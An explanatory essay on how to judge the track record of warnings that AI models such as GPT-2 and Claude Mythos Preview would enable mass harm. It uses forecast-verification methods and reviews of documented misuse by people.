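# The track record of warnings that AI models already in use would enable mass harm

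## What these warnings are and why their record matters

Since 2019, AI laboratories, officials and researchers have warned that particular AI models, already built or on the market, would let people do harm on a large scale. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic issued such a warning about its own Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave the model to about fifty chosen organisations instead of the public. Commentators immediately recalled February 2019, when OpenAI had withheld a text generator called GPT-2 for fear that people would misuse it. Alberto Romero wrote in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing* (2026) that the industry had "come full circle". According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, no major developer had judged a model too dangerous for the public in the seven years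 between.

Some of the people were the same, too. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* traced the parallel through Jack Clark, who handled the public side of the GPT-2 decision as OpenAI's policy director and later co-founded Anthropic. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-wrote OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Journalists describe both decisions with the phrase "too dangerous to release", but neither company's announcement uses it. OpenAI wrote of "concerns about malicious applications", called its decision an experiment, and said it was not sure the decision was right. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) warned more strongly that if such abilities spread, the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

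People drew opposite lessons from the comparison. The Decoder stressed a difference, that Anthropic had published concrete findings to back its decision. The journalist Mathew Ingram (2026), in *The Anthropic AI danger chickens come home to roost*, recalled that he and others had been reminded of the boy who cried wolf, because some people took Anthropic's repeated talk of danger for marketing. Both treat past warnings as evidence about a new one. That evidence matters because a mistaken warning can do harm, as can ignoring a sound one. Within about ten days of the Mythos announcement, German banks were consulting the authorities about it. In June, after researchers working for Amazon had found a way round the safeguards on one of two successor models, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both. Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners, so it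 withdrew the models from everyone until 1 July. Several of the critics Ingram quotes thought that Anthropic's own warnings had helped to bring about the order, and a number of security specialists called the order itself dangerous.

### The basic terms

A language model is a program trained to predict the next word of a text. GPT-2, for example, was trained on 8 million web pages. Given an opening, such a model can write pages of text by repeatedly predicting a word and adding it. Chatbots and the models that write computer code grew out of the same method. A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its weights, the numbers set in training that determine what the model produces, have been published. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can filter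 requests, check who its customers are and close accounts. Once it publishes them, it can no longer restrict what people do with their copies.

A warning is a public statement that a named model or class of models will enable serious harm, or could soon do so. Many warnings contain a current-capability claim, which is a claim about what existing models can enable. Anthropic made one in April 2026 when it wrote that AI models "can surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the same warning, it forecast that such abilities would soon spread to people less committed to using them safely.

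Claims about what a current model can do are quicker to check because testers can set the model tasks, compare its results with people's, and watch what users do with it. Claims about future systems can't be tested this way until those systems exist. In 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton expected AI smarter than humans within 5 to 20 years, and nobody can show that forecast to be wrong before 2043. By contrast, more than seven years of evidence about GPT-2 are already available.

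This advantage shrinks when a company keeps its model private. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport complained that it was hard to tell how much better Mythos was because Anthropic had not released it. Criminals also cannot misuse a withheld model. People with access may be able to test its skills at once, but the harm feared from its release stays hypothetical until the model, or an equally capable rival, reaches the public.

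The harms come in two kinds. Mass harm means many deaths, or the disruption of something a whole society relies on, from one event or campaign, such as an attack that shuts down a country's power grid. Diffuse harm falls on many people one at a time, as when a swindler empties one bank account after another. It can still be large in total. Anthropic guesses that cybercrime of every sort costs the world around $500 billion a year, or about $60 per person. The distinction matters for scoring because evidence about one kind of harm neither confirms nor refutes a warning about the other. A rise in fraud, for example, does not confirm a warning that hackers will black out a country.

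Uplift is how much better a person does a harmful task with an AI model than with the tools they had before. For example, if 1,000 people attempt something difficult and dangerous with textbooks and a search engine, 10 might succeed. If another 1,000 equally skilled people also have a chatbot, 15 might succeed. The uplift is then 5 successes per 1,000 attempts, or half a percentage point, and the chatbot has made success 1.5 times as likely. Reporting only that 15 people succeeded with the help of AI overstates its contribution threefold, since about 10 of them would have succeeded anyway. An uplift of half a percentage point hardly matters for petty fraud, but it would be terrible for a task where a single success could kill thousands.

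The starting point matters as much as the result, because "the tools they had before" include last year's models. Much of Newport's case against the alarm over Mythos depends on this comparison. He argued that earlier models could already find and exploit software flaws, so only the improvement over them was new, and he judged that improvement incremental.

### The four possible results of a warning

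Weather forecasters have long had to score warnings of rare and destructive events, and their scheme also works for warnings about AI models. A forecaster either warns or does not, and the event either happens or does not, which gives four combinations. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research calls them hits (correct warnings), false alarms, misses and correct negatives (correct silences).

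A classic example, which the Australian weather research centre CAWCR sets out, dates from 1884. Sergeant John Finley began to issue tornado forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States. His results were these:

| | Tornado came | No tornado came |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 (correct warnings) | 72 (false alarms) |
| Finley forecast none | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct silences) |

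Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time across 2,803 forecasts. A critic pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. That approach would also have missed all 51 tornadoes, 28 of which Finley caught. His warnings were informative even though nearly three-quarters of them were false alarms. A tornado followed 28% of his warnings, compared with 1.8% of all his forecasts, so a tornado was about fifteen times as likely after a warning as after an average forecast.

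If only the top row had survived, readers would know of 28 correct warnings and 72 false alarms, and would probably conclude that Finley was a poor forecaster. They could not work out what share of the tornadoes he had caught, or how much safer the regions were when he gave no warning. A list of famous AI warnings is like that top row, because it includes only cases where someone gave a warning. It leaves out the misses, which are serious harms that the prominent warnings did not stress, and the correct silences, which are models that came out without a prominent warning and did no serious harm. Omitting the misses makes the people who warn look more accurate than they were, while omitting the correct silences makes them look less accurate by hiding how often they rightly saw no cause for alarm.

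Unlike Finley's tornado forecast, a warning about an AI model may help prevent the harm it predicts, because the model's maker may restrict it or the public may take more care. A warning about AI is therefore a false alarm only if the predicted harm did not occur in the stated time and there is no sign that precautions prevented it.

### The main warnings since 2019

| Date | Models | Who warned | Harm foreseen | Kind of harm |
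|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | Misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, spam and phishing | Mostly diffuse |
| From 2023 | Chatbots | Laboratories, officials and researchers | People without specialist training get help in making biological weapons | Mass |
| 2023 to 2025 | Chatbots and coding models | Security researchers and officials | More people can carry out cyberattacks, and skilled attackers work faster | Mostly diffuse |
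| 2024 | Generators of images, voices and video | Officials and researchers | Deepfakes deceive voters and disrupt elections | Mass, if they upset a national election |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview and models like it | Anthropic | Attackers find and exploit flaws in the software behind banks, hospitals and power grids | Both |

These warnings differ greatly in the scale of harm they describe. Nothing on OpenAI's 2019 list of malicious uses for GPT-2 involved mass deaths. OpenAI came closest to describing mass harm when it remarked that new technologies were making disinformation campaigns cheaper to wage. The biological warnings concerned attacks that could kill very large numbers of people. Someone who cites GPT-2 as a reason to doubt a warning about pathogens would need to explain why a judgment about one kind of claim applies to the other.

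### Two readings of the record

On one view, repeated false alarms should make the next warning less credible, just as people reasonably trust a witness less after several mistakes, even sincere ones. The people issuing the warnings also have something to gain. The developer Simon Willison (2026) observed in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that calling a model too dangerous to release "is a great way to build buzz" around it. The cybersecurity professor Peter Swire told Scientific American that security vendors and companies' own security officers have their own reason to dwell on the worst case. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, added that organisations rarely suffer commercially for "predicting calamity". Newport went furthest, proposing to discount the companies' claims almost entirely until somebody outside had verified them.

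This is a reason to discount a company's own claims, but not to discount independent evidence. Willison himself thought Anthropic's caution was warranted because maintainers of widely used software, who had no stake in the company, were reporting a sudden, large increase in good AI-written bug reports. Martin called Mythos "a big deal", though not the end of the world.

The other reading is that warnings of rare disasters always look like false alarms until a disaster happens. Scott Alexander illustrated this at Astral Codex Ten in February 2022 with a story about an island whose volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting in any year. Some of the queen's advisers study the lava and occasionally raise an alarm. Others secretly consult a rock inscribed "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING", and they are right 99.9% of the time. The queen punishes the false alarms and promotes the confident advisers.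 When the lava changes five hundred years later, nobody at court knows how to read it, and everyone dies.

The court could learn little from five hundred quiet years. If the yearly chance of an eruption is 1 in 1,000, the probability of that many quiet years in a row is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61%, compared with 100% if the volcano could never erupt. The quiet years are therefore only weak evidence against the honest advisers. They would be very strong evidence against someone who had given even odds of an eruption every year, since on that forecast the probability of even ten quiet years in a row is below 1 in 1,000. So how much a run of false alarms should count against the people who raised them depends on how likely they said the harm was.

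The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research accepts that forecasters may be right to warn too often on purpose when missing an event would have serious consequences, as with fog at an airport. On her blog World Spirit Sock Puppet, Katja Grace applies the same reasoning to the boy who cried wolf. She argues that if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than turning out for nothing, up to ninety-nine false alarms are worth it to stop one attack. This holds only if turning out saves the flock and the villagers still come at the hundredth cry. People who hold the first view mainly doubt that the villagers would keep coming.

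Grace grants that her argument could excuse any number of alarms, because someone who only warns of unlikely events can always say afterwards that the event was unlikely. She still wants to hold such people accountable, so she proposes collecting the predictions that people and movements have made and scoring them properly.

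## How to turn a warning into a claim that can be checked

Many of the past predictions that Grace proposes scoring cannot be scored as they stand. *Using Inferred Probabilities to Measure the Accuracy of Imprecise Forecasts*, from the American research organisation MITRE, says that most real-world forecasts are vague about both the event and the forecaster's confidence. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* quotes Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasters: "Fuzzy thinking can never be proven wrong." Vague forecasts cannot be proven right either, so good forecasters who make them do not get the credit they deserve.

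Turning a warning into a claim that can be checked means specifying which model would be misused, by whom, for what harm, on what scale, by what date, with what probability, and on what conditions. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (Meneses, 2021) collects eleven warnings that could be restated this way. In one, Senator Marco Rubio said that threatening the United States used to take aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, but that a realistic fake video could now do it.

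| Question | Rubio's answer | A version that strangers could check |
|---|---|---|
| Which model? | None named | Any AI video tool open to the public by November 2020 |
| Who would misuse it? | Someone who wants to threaten the United States | A foreign government |
| For what harm? | Undermined elections and a "tremendous crisis" | A state delays certifying its presidential result and gives a fake video as the reason |
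| On what scale? | The whole country | At least one state that could change the winner |
| By what date? | None | 20 January 2021 |
| With what probability? | "Could" | 5% |
| On what conditions? | None | Social networks keep the rules they had in 2019 |

The right-hand column is made up, and Rubio might have rejected every line of it. A scorer who forgets this will grade him on a forecast he never gave. It is best to ask whoever gave the warning what they meant. If that isn't possible, writing "no date" or "no probability" is fairer than guessing, and so is scoring a mild reading and a strong one separately.

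The implications of a warning can depend on who is expected to misuse the model. OpenAI's list of feared uses for GPT-2 was vague about who would carry them out. The day after it appeared, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard guessed in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that the most likely culprit was a foreign government running a disinformation campaign. He also estimated that training a copy of the model would cost about $100,000. That would deter a small organisation but hardly a government. If Howard was right, withholding GPT-2 could delay the most worrying misuser by a few months but could not stop it.

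A claim about the scale of harm needs both a number and a measure to check it against. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares two measures of cybercrime. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. The worldwide estimate is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That interval is so wide that the estimate might not reveal a doubling in damage caused by AI. The FBI's figure would show a doubling more readily, but it leaves out most of the harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives a tenfold rise in damage as an example of a prediction that yearly figures could contradict. It says predictions that use words like "significantly" are much harder to falsify.

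A warning without a date can't be shown to be wrong, because the harm could still come later. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) argues that researchers prepared for a political catastrophe that did not arrive, but acknowledges that the 2028 election cycle may look different from the one in 2024. Words for probability are nearly as hard to check, because people mean different odds by them. In the 1950s the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what odds they had in mind when they jointly approved the phrase "a serious possibility", and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

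*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks. If business went on as usual, the experts gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If governments and companies took pragmatic precautions, only five stayed above 10%. Because the forecast depends so much on these conditions, anyone who checks it in 2030 will first have to decide which of the two scenarios the world resembled.

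### The clarity test

Decision analysts test a restatement by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future but has no judgment. The claim passes if the clairvoyant could tell whether the event happened without asking what the claim meant. A more practical test for an old warning is whether two strangers, given the same records, would agree on whether it came true. *‘Operationalizable’ questions*, a guide for people who write forecasting questions, borrows an example of a failed question from Tetlock: "Will the US decline as a world power?"

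Even a claim that looks precise can leave people disagreeing about whether it came true. Bettors on the site Kalshi wagered nearly $20 million on who would be Time magazine's Person of the Year, and Time chose the "Architects of AI". Futurism's *Resolved to No* reports that people who had bet on "AI" demanded their winnings because the word was on the cover. Others, looking at the same cover, replied that Time was never going to name AI itself as a person.

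A claim can also pass the test and still measure the wrong thing. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the question's rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came, so the official answer was no.

### The 2018 deepfake wager

In June 2018 some researchers attached a number and a date to a fear about AI. They bet on whether, by the end of 2018, anyone would create a deepfake of a political candidate that got more than 2 million views before somebody debunked it, as IEEE Spectrum described in *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal* (2018). The deadline fell eight weeks after the US midterm elections that everyone had in mind. The "yes" camp would get Manhattan cocktails if such a video appeared, and the "no" camp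 would get tiki drinks if it didn't.

The "no" camp seems to have won the bet, though apparently nobody announced the result. On 13 December, Tim Hwang, who directed a Harvard and MIT programme on the ethics of AI, wrote in Undark's *How worried should we be about deepfakes* (2018) that deepfakes had not appeared in the midterms. InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* also reported that they had not affected the vote. The "yes" camp could still have won if a deepfake had met the terms of the bet in the remaining eighteen days, but there is no sign that one did.

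Without a deadline there would have been little to bet on, because even the "no" side thought a successful political deepfake was a matter of when, as ISPR's *Presence and deepfake video* noted in July 2018. People who bet that it would happen in 2018 were wrong. With a deadline seven years later, they could at least have argued that they had won. In June 2025, DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* reported that a fake of Mark Carney announcing transport regulations had passed two million views. They would still have had to show that a sitting prime minister counted as a candidate and that the video got those views before it was debunked.

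As IEEE Spectrum reported them, the bet's terms also left open whether views on different sites added up and whether an obvious joke counted. They excluded cheap fakes, which are misleading media made without AI. That autumn the White House shared a video of the CNN reporter Jim Acosta that someone had sped up to make him look violent towards an intern. Hwang used it to argue that deceiving people takes no more than a fast-forward button. The video would not have counted towards the bet, however many people watched it.

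### The chain from capability to harm

Two million views would not have shown that a deepfake had changed a single vote, either. The wager tested one step on the way from a clever model to a damaged election. For a model to cause serious harm, all of the following have to hold:

1. The model can do the task.
2. Someone wants it done, and tries.
3. They get past the safeguards.
4. They do better than they would have with existing tools.
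5. The result reaches its target.
6. The target cannot absorb the damage.

Warnings tend to focus on the first link, which is also the easiest for laboratories to test. The second depends on what people want. One commentator quoted by Meneses thought that people with deepfake software were more interested in pornography than in bringing down governments. The third link barely applies to open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its refusals.

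Hwang's scepticism in 2018 rested mostly on the fourth link. He argued that propagandists want the most disinformation for the least money, and that a simple Photoshop job or a false caption was cheaper than machine learning and worked about as well. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) calls the danger a model adds beyond existing alternatives its marginal risk. It rates the marginal risk of open-weight models as low for finding software flaws but considerable for making fake sexual images. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations as of November 2026 did not systematically compare models with the alternatives.

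On the fifth link, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We looked at 78 election deepfakes* argues that AI lowers the cost of producing misinformation but not of distributing it, and that distribution is the bottleneck. The sixth link covers whatever limits the damage afterwards, such as a hospital's backups or a newspaper's fact-checkers. Hwang even counted the alarm about deepfakes as a defence, because it alerted the public to them.

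The warning fails if any link fails, even though people may still be hurt. When only the fourth link fails, the attack happens, but the attackers would have managed it without the model, so the attack does not confirm the warning.

Suppose someone warns that within a year a criminal group will use a certain chatbot to shut down a large hospital for a week. The probabilities below are made up.

| Link | Probability | Probability that every link so far holds |
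|---|---|---|
| The chatbot can write the attack software | 80% | 80% |
| The group wants to attack a hospital, and tries | 90% | 72% |
| It gets past the chatbot's safeguards | 50% | 36% |
| It does better than it would with older tools | 40% | 14.4% |
| The attack gets into the hospital's computers | 50% | 7.2% |
| The hospital cannot absorb the damage | 30% | 2.2% |

Four of the six links each have at least a 50% chance of holding, but the chance that all six hold is only about 1 in 46. The right-hand column comes from multiplying the probabilities together, which is correct only if the links are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the probability of success at another.

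They rarely are. For example, half of all hospitals might run their computers well and half badly. The attack might get into 10% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones, which averages to the 50% in the table. If 5% of the good ones and 55% of the bad ones could not cope with the damage, the average would be 30%. But nine in ten of the hospitals the attack gets into would be badly run, so 50% of the hospitals it gets into could not cope. The chance of disaster would therefore rise from 2.2% to 3.6%.

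Dependence can also lower the answer. Groups skilled enough to get past the safeguards may be the ones that need the chatbot least. If only 10% of the groups that get past them gain anything from it, the fourth figure drops from 40% to 10%, and the chance of disaster falls from 3.6% to 0.9%. On their own, the six percentages in the table are compatible with any answer from zero to 30%, the lowest of the six.

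Estimating the probability of each link given that all the earlier ones have held avoids this problem. Multiplying the probabilities is then exact. Anterola and colleagues define the steps of a cyberattack this way, though they admit that their model neglects correlation between stages. Sceptics have particular reason to be careful, because anyone can make a disaster look unlikely by splitting the chain into more links. Six links at 90% each give an overall probability of 53%, and twelve give 28%.

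Having separate routes to the same harm raises its probability. A group might get into the hospital either by tricking an employee with a fake email or by exploiting a software flaw. If each has a 30% chance of working, independently of the other, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. The number of attackers matters even more. With fifty such groups, each with an independent 2.2% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66%. It is nearer 60% if the scorer accounts for the fact that all fifty depend on the same chatbot and fail together if it cannot write the software. Anyone restating a warning therefore has to specify whether its probability is for one attempt or for everybody's attempts in a year. Murray and colleagues separately estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if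 it does.

### Scoring the wrong claim

People who don't restate a warning as a checkable claim sometimes judge the headline instead of the statement. For example, some judge OpenAI by the phrase "too dangerous to release", which did not appear in its GPT-2 announcement. Within a day of that announcement, Howard complained that he had yet to see a critic engage properly with what OpenAI's researchers "actually said".

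Others treat a warning that something could happen as a prediction that it will. Meneses, for example, introduces his list as the work of people who "predicted the worst" for 2020, but it includes the law professor Danielle Citron's remark that deepfakes "could undermine the democratic process by tipping an election". One election that no deepfake tipped is only weak evidence against that remark. The list also includes a stronger claim, from an article Citron co-wrote, that well-timed fakes were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later". That claim has no deadline, so no single election can refute it. Either claim would have needed a probability and a date to be scored properly.

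The third mistake is to treat a forecast about later models as a claim about present ones. For example, someone might test a chatbot from 2023, find that it gave little help with biological weapons, and count that against Dario Amodei's testimony to the US Senate that July, even though he was describing systems he expected in two to three years. Conversely, someone whose warning about a present model proves wrong could avoid admitting it by saying afterwards that they meant a later model.

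## GPT-2: checking a warning by watching for misuse

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 is the oldest of the main warnings. OpenAI tried to check it by releasing the model in stages and looking for misuse after each one.

The full GPT-2 model, which OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. When given the opening of a text about a familiar subject such as Brexit, it wrote a reasonable continuation about half the time. It could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI withheld this version and published a much smaller one. It listed four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse or fake posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money).

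The list included no dates or probabilities. OpenAI also left unclear whether it was warning about GPT-2 itself or about models of its kind. The announcement refers to "systems like GPT-2" and to large language models generally, and OpenAI wrote that it expected its concerns might grow over time. The warning therefore needs two scores, one for the narrow claim that people would misuse GPT-2 on a large scale if they got hold of it, and one for the broad claim that people would sooner or later put language models to these four uses.

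### The release in four steps

OpenAI knew that other researchers could build a copy. It hoped that holding back the full model would limit how many did so at first and give everyone more time to discuss the consequences. In May it named its approach staged release, which means publishing a model in steps, starting with smaller or more restricted versions, while watching for misuse.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | Credibility score out of 10 |
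|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Not scored |
| May | 355 million | About a quarter | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | Half | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | All | 6.91 |

Researchers at Cornell University produced the credibility scores by asking readers to rate texts from the three larger versions.

### What OpenAI could and could not see

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, sorted the people who might misuse GPT-2 into three tiers. The lowest tier consisted of people with little skill or money, some of them ideologues and some merely curious. The middle tier consisted of moderately good programmers who might build something like a spam tool. The top tier consisted of skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as hackers working for a state.

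OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation and organised hate movements. It found people discussing how GPT-2 might be misused, but nobody writing code or instructions to misuse it. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the people involved showed little understanding of machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the February announcement had prompted the discussion, so the warning itself had probably brought the model to the attention of some people who wanted to misuse it.

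When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and added that it could not be aware of every threat. This is reasonably good evidence about amateurs, who often organise in public, but poor evidence about governments, which don't. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that state-level groups are harder to monitor, and they knew of several governments that had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

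Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that amateurs are misusing the model, and an 80% chance that monitoring forums would reveal it if they were. If the monitoring finds nothing, she should lower her probability of amateur misuse from 50% to about 17%. Suppose she also thinks there is a 50% chance that a government is misusing the model, but only a 10% chance that monitoring would reveal it. Finding nothing should then lower her probability of government misuse only to about 47%.

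Like Howard, Solaiman and colleagues thought the state-level groups were the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2. But they expected staged release to affect mainly less capable misusers. The state-level groups were therefore a gap in both OpenAI's precaution and its monitoring for misuse.

### Testing whether anyone could misuse it

OpenAI also asked outside researchers what a determined person could do with the model. At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain gave GPT-2 the opening of a real New York Times article, had it write the rest, and showed the results to readers. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of readers in one group found the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for genuine Times articles. But a person had chosen which of the model's attempts readers saw. In one round, the researchers kept only the most readable three or four of every twenty.

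Kreps and McCain then replaced the human selection with a script that screened out obviously faulty texts. Readers rated the remaining texts for clarity, accuracy and believability, which together made up the credibility score. Roughly doubling the model from 355 million to 774 million parameters raised the score by 0.65 points, and doubling it again added only 0.19. OpenAI took the small second gain as a reason to publish the full model, but it could also mean that the August release had already given forgers most of the benefit. Many readers who noticed errors or missing sources still rated a story as credible because it sounded plausible.

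Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested whether GPT-2 could produce extremist propaganda. They fine-tuned versions of it, training each further on a small collection of texts, to imitate white supremacists, jihadist Islamists, anarchists and Marxist-Leninists. The white supremacist collection consisted of manifestos by mass shooters. The researchers then had each version complete a sentence about the greatest danger facing the world. The versions quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources and mostly kept to the right ideology, though one of the white supremacist outputs contained several lines arguing that the left should destroy Christianity. The model had apparently learned this from a manifesto that set out its opponents' arguments in order to rebut them.

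OpenAI also built a detector that recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time. A detector with that accuracy would be nearly useless on its own. Suppose machines write 1% of the posts on a website, and the detector is right about 95% of machine posts and 95% of human ones. In every 10,000 posts, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 from machines but also flag 495 of the 9,900 from people, so about five in six flagged posts would be human. OpenAI thought a working detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate, which would reduce the number of human posts flagged in this example to about ten.

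These tests showed that GPT-2 could write persuasive falsehoods, at least with some human help, and that readers and software would struggle to catch them. Harm also required someone to want to misuse the model and try. OpenAI monitored forums for signs of this and found almost none.

### The dispute over withholding it

The day after the announcement, Howard reported that most academics who worked on language models had reacted badly. They said that GPT-2 was nothing special, just largely a bigger version of an earlier model, and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to get publicity. Howard thought the first complaint missed the point, because every layperson he had spoken to was amazed, and because showing that something can be done is usually harder than doing it again. He wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI should publish the model, since publishing it would bring the misuse sooner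 but withholding it would leave the public with fewer defences.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. He worried most about astroturfing, or faking widespread public support. Someone had already sent the US Federal Communications Commission fake comments backing the end of its net neutrality rules, but the comments were recognizable as fake because they all used nearly the same format. GPT-2 could have made every comment different. Zelikman thought the model "probably won't break the internet" but could make it much worse. He also expected somebody to put a copy online within a few months.

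He was right about the copies, since by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One replicator was Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich. He wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on it, using computers that Google lent him for free. He planned to publish the full-sized model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but he changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

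Gokaslan and Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, and their colleagues released their own 1.5-billion-parameter model in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. It did about as well as the original on most standard tests. In *OpenGPT-2*, they valued the computing at about $50,000, which was Howard's estimate before he doubled it to allow for trial and error. By November, other developers had published models larger than GPT-2.

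In *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Vanya Cohen, one of the two students, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model had slowed down defenders more than the people trying to copy it. He argued that large language models were the best tools for detecting the text they wrote. OpenAI's experiments partly contradicted this. A detector built on a model that does not generate text did better than one built on a GPT-2 of similar size. But the better detector had to learn from examples of GPT-2's writing, so defenders did need something from OpenAI, which had published a large set of them in May.

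Other people judged the decision as practice for future cases. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that staged release had achieved little for a model so easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, to which OpenAI belonged, called it "a useful experiment". Oren Etzioni, whose institute had released its own text generator in stages, applauded the intention but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted". OpenAI's Jack Clark answered that the field would one day need examples of how to handle dangerous research, and somebody had to create them.

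The ease of copying GPT-2 weakens the case for withholding it but doesn't show that the warning was wrong. If anything, it made the danger greater, since any group with $50,000 could have built the model. It also makes the lack of visible misuse more informative, because from late August anyone could download a full-size model, and OpenAI still saw no sign of people doing harm with it. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI wanted publicity, because a sincere company and a cynical one could have published the same announcement.

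### What happened to the four feared uses

GPT-2 was soon out of date. By May 2024, anyone could rent a powerful server and train a copy of the smallest version in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024). The broad claim therefore has to be checked against later models, especially the chatbots that became popular after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

**Misleading news articles.** In April 2023 the news-rating company NewsGuard counted 49 websites, in seven languages, written mostly or entirely by AI. Some published hundreds of articles a day, according to iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites*. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues) put the count at 3,006 by March 2026. The Decoder reported that the count had doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month.

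Some of that growth may come from better searching. *The rise of AI-generated news websites*, from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, explains that NewsGuard made its first count by searching the web for phrases that chatbots commonly produce. That method would have missed any site whose owner deleted the phrases. NewsGuard (2026) now works with a company that makes AI-detection software. Still, better searching is unlikely to account for a sixtyfold rise, and people are clearly now using AI this way. The motive is often more mundane than the one people feared in 2019, since many of the sites exist to collect advertising money. That money often comes from well-known brands that do not know where their advertisements appear.

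Propagandists have also used chatbots to place articles in publications run by people. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned Iranian accounts whose operators had invented seven Western journalists. The operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran, and to pitch them to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 of the articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI* reported, though that doesn't show how many people read the articles. But one of the fake journalists posted on a section of the American site Daily Kos where anyone can publish without an editor's review.

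The earliest article dates from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026, so each invented journalist published about one a month, few enough for one person to write. OpenAI had worried in 2019 about deceptive text "at scale", but here the model mainly contributed good English. In *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that ChatGPT had made the articles sound authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish them. He thought an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with that a few years earlier. That is uplift, though Russia had managed something similar without a chatbot in 2017, using a fictitious journalist called Alice Donovan.

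**Impersonation.** The seven journalists were invented, so they match OpenAI's warning about impersonating "others" only on a loose reading. The deceptive employment schemes in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) fit it more closely. Impersonators have also used cloned voices, which a text generator can't produce.

People have repeatedly used AI to make fake social media posts, usually with poor results. OpenAI (2025) caught Iranian operators posting AI-written tweets from accounts that posed as Latinos. A typical tweet got 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments. OpenAI (2025) also followed an operation whose main X account had 172 followers and never got more than four retweets for a post. Its videos with an AI newsreader did better, averaging about 5,100 views on YouTube, but OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone shared them. In 2026 operators in China posted about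 American data centres, and OpenAI again found no meaningful spread. These cases all concern fake posts, so they are not evidence about automated abuse, which OpenAI had also listed.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) offers an explanation. Some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, and much of the difference seems to have come from how popular the posting accounts were. A language model makes posts cheap to produce but doesn't supply an audience. The Iranians who used fake journalists did better because they reached the audiences of existing publications.

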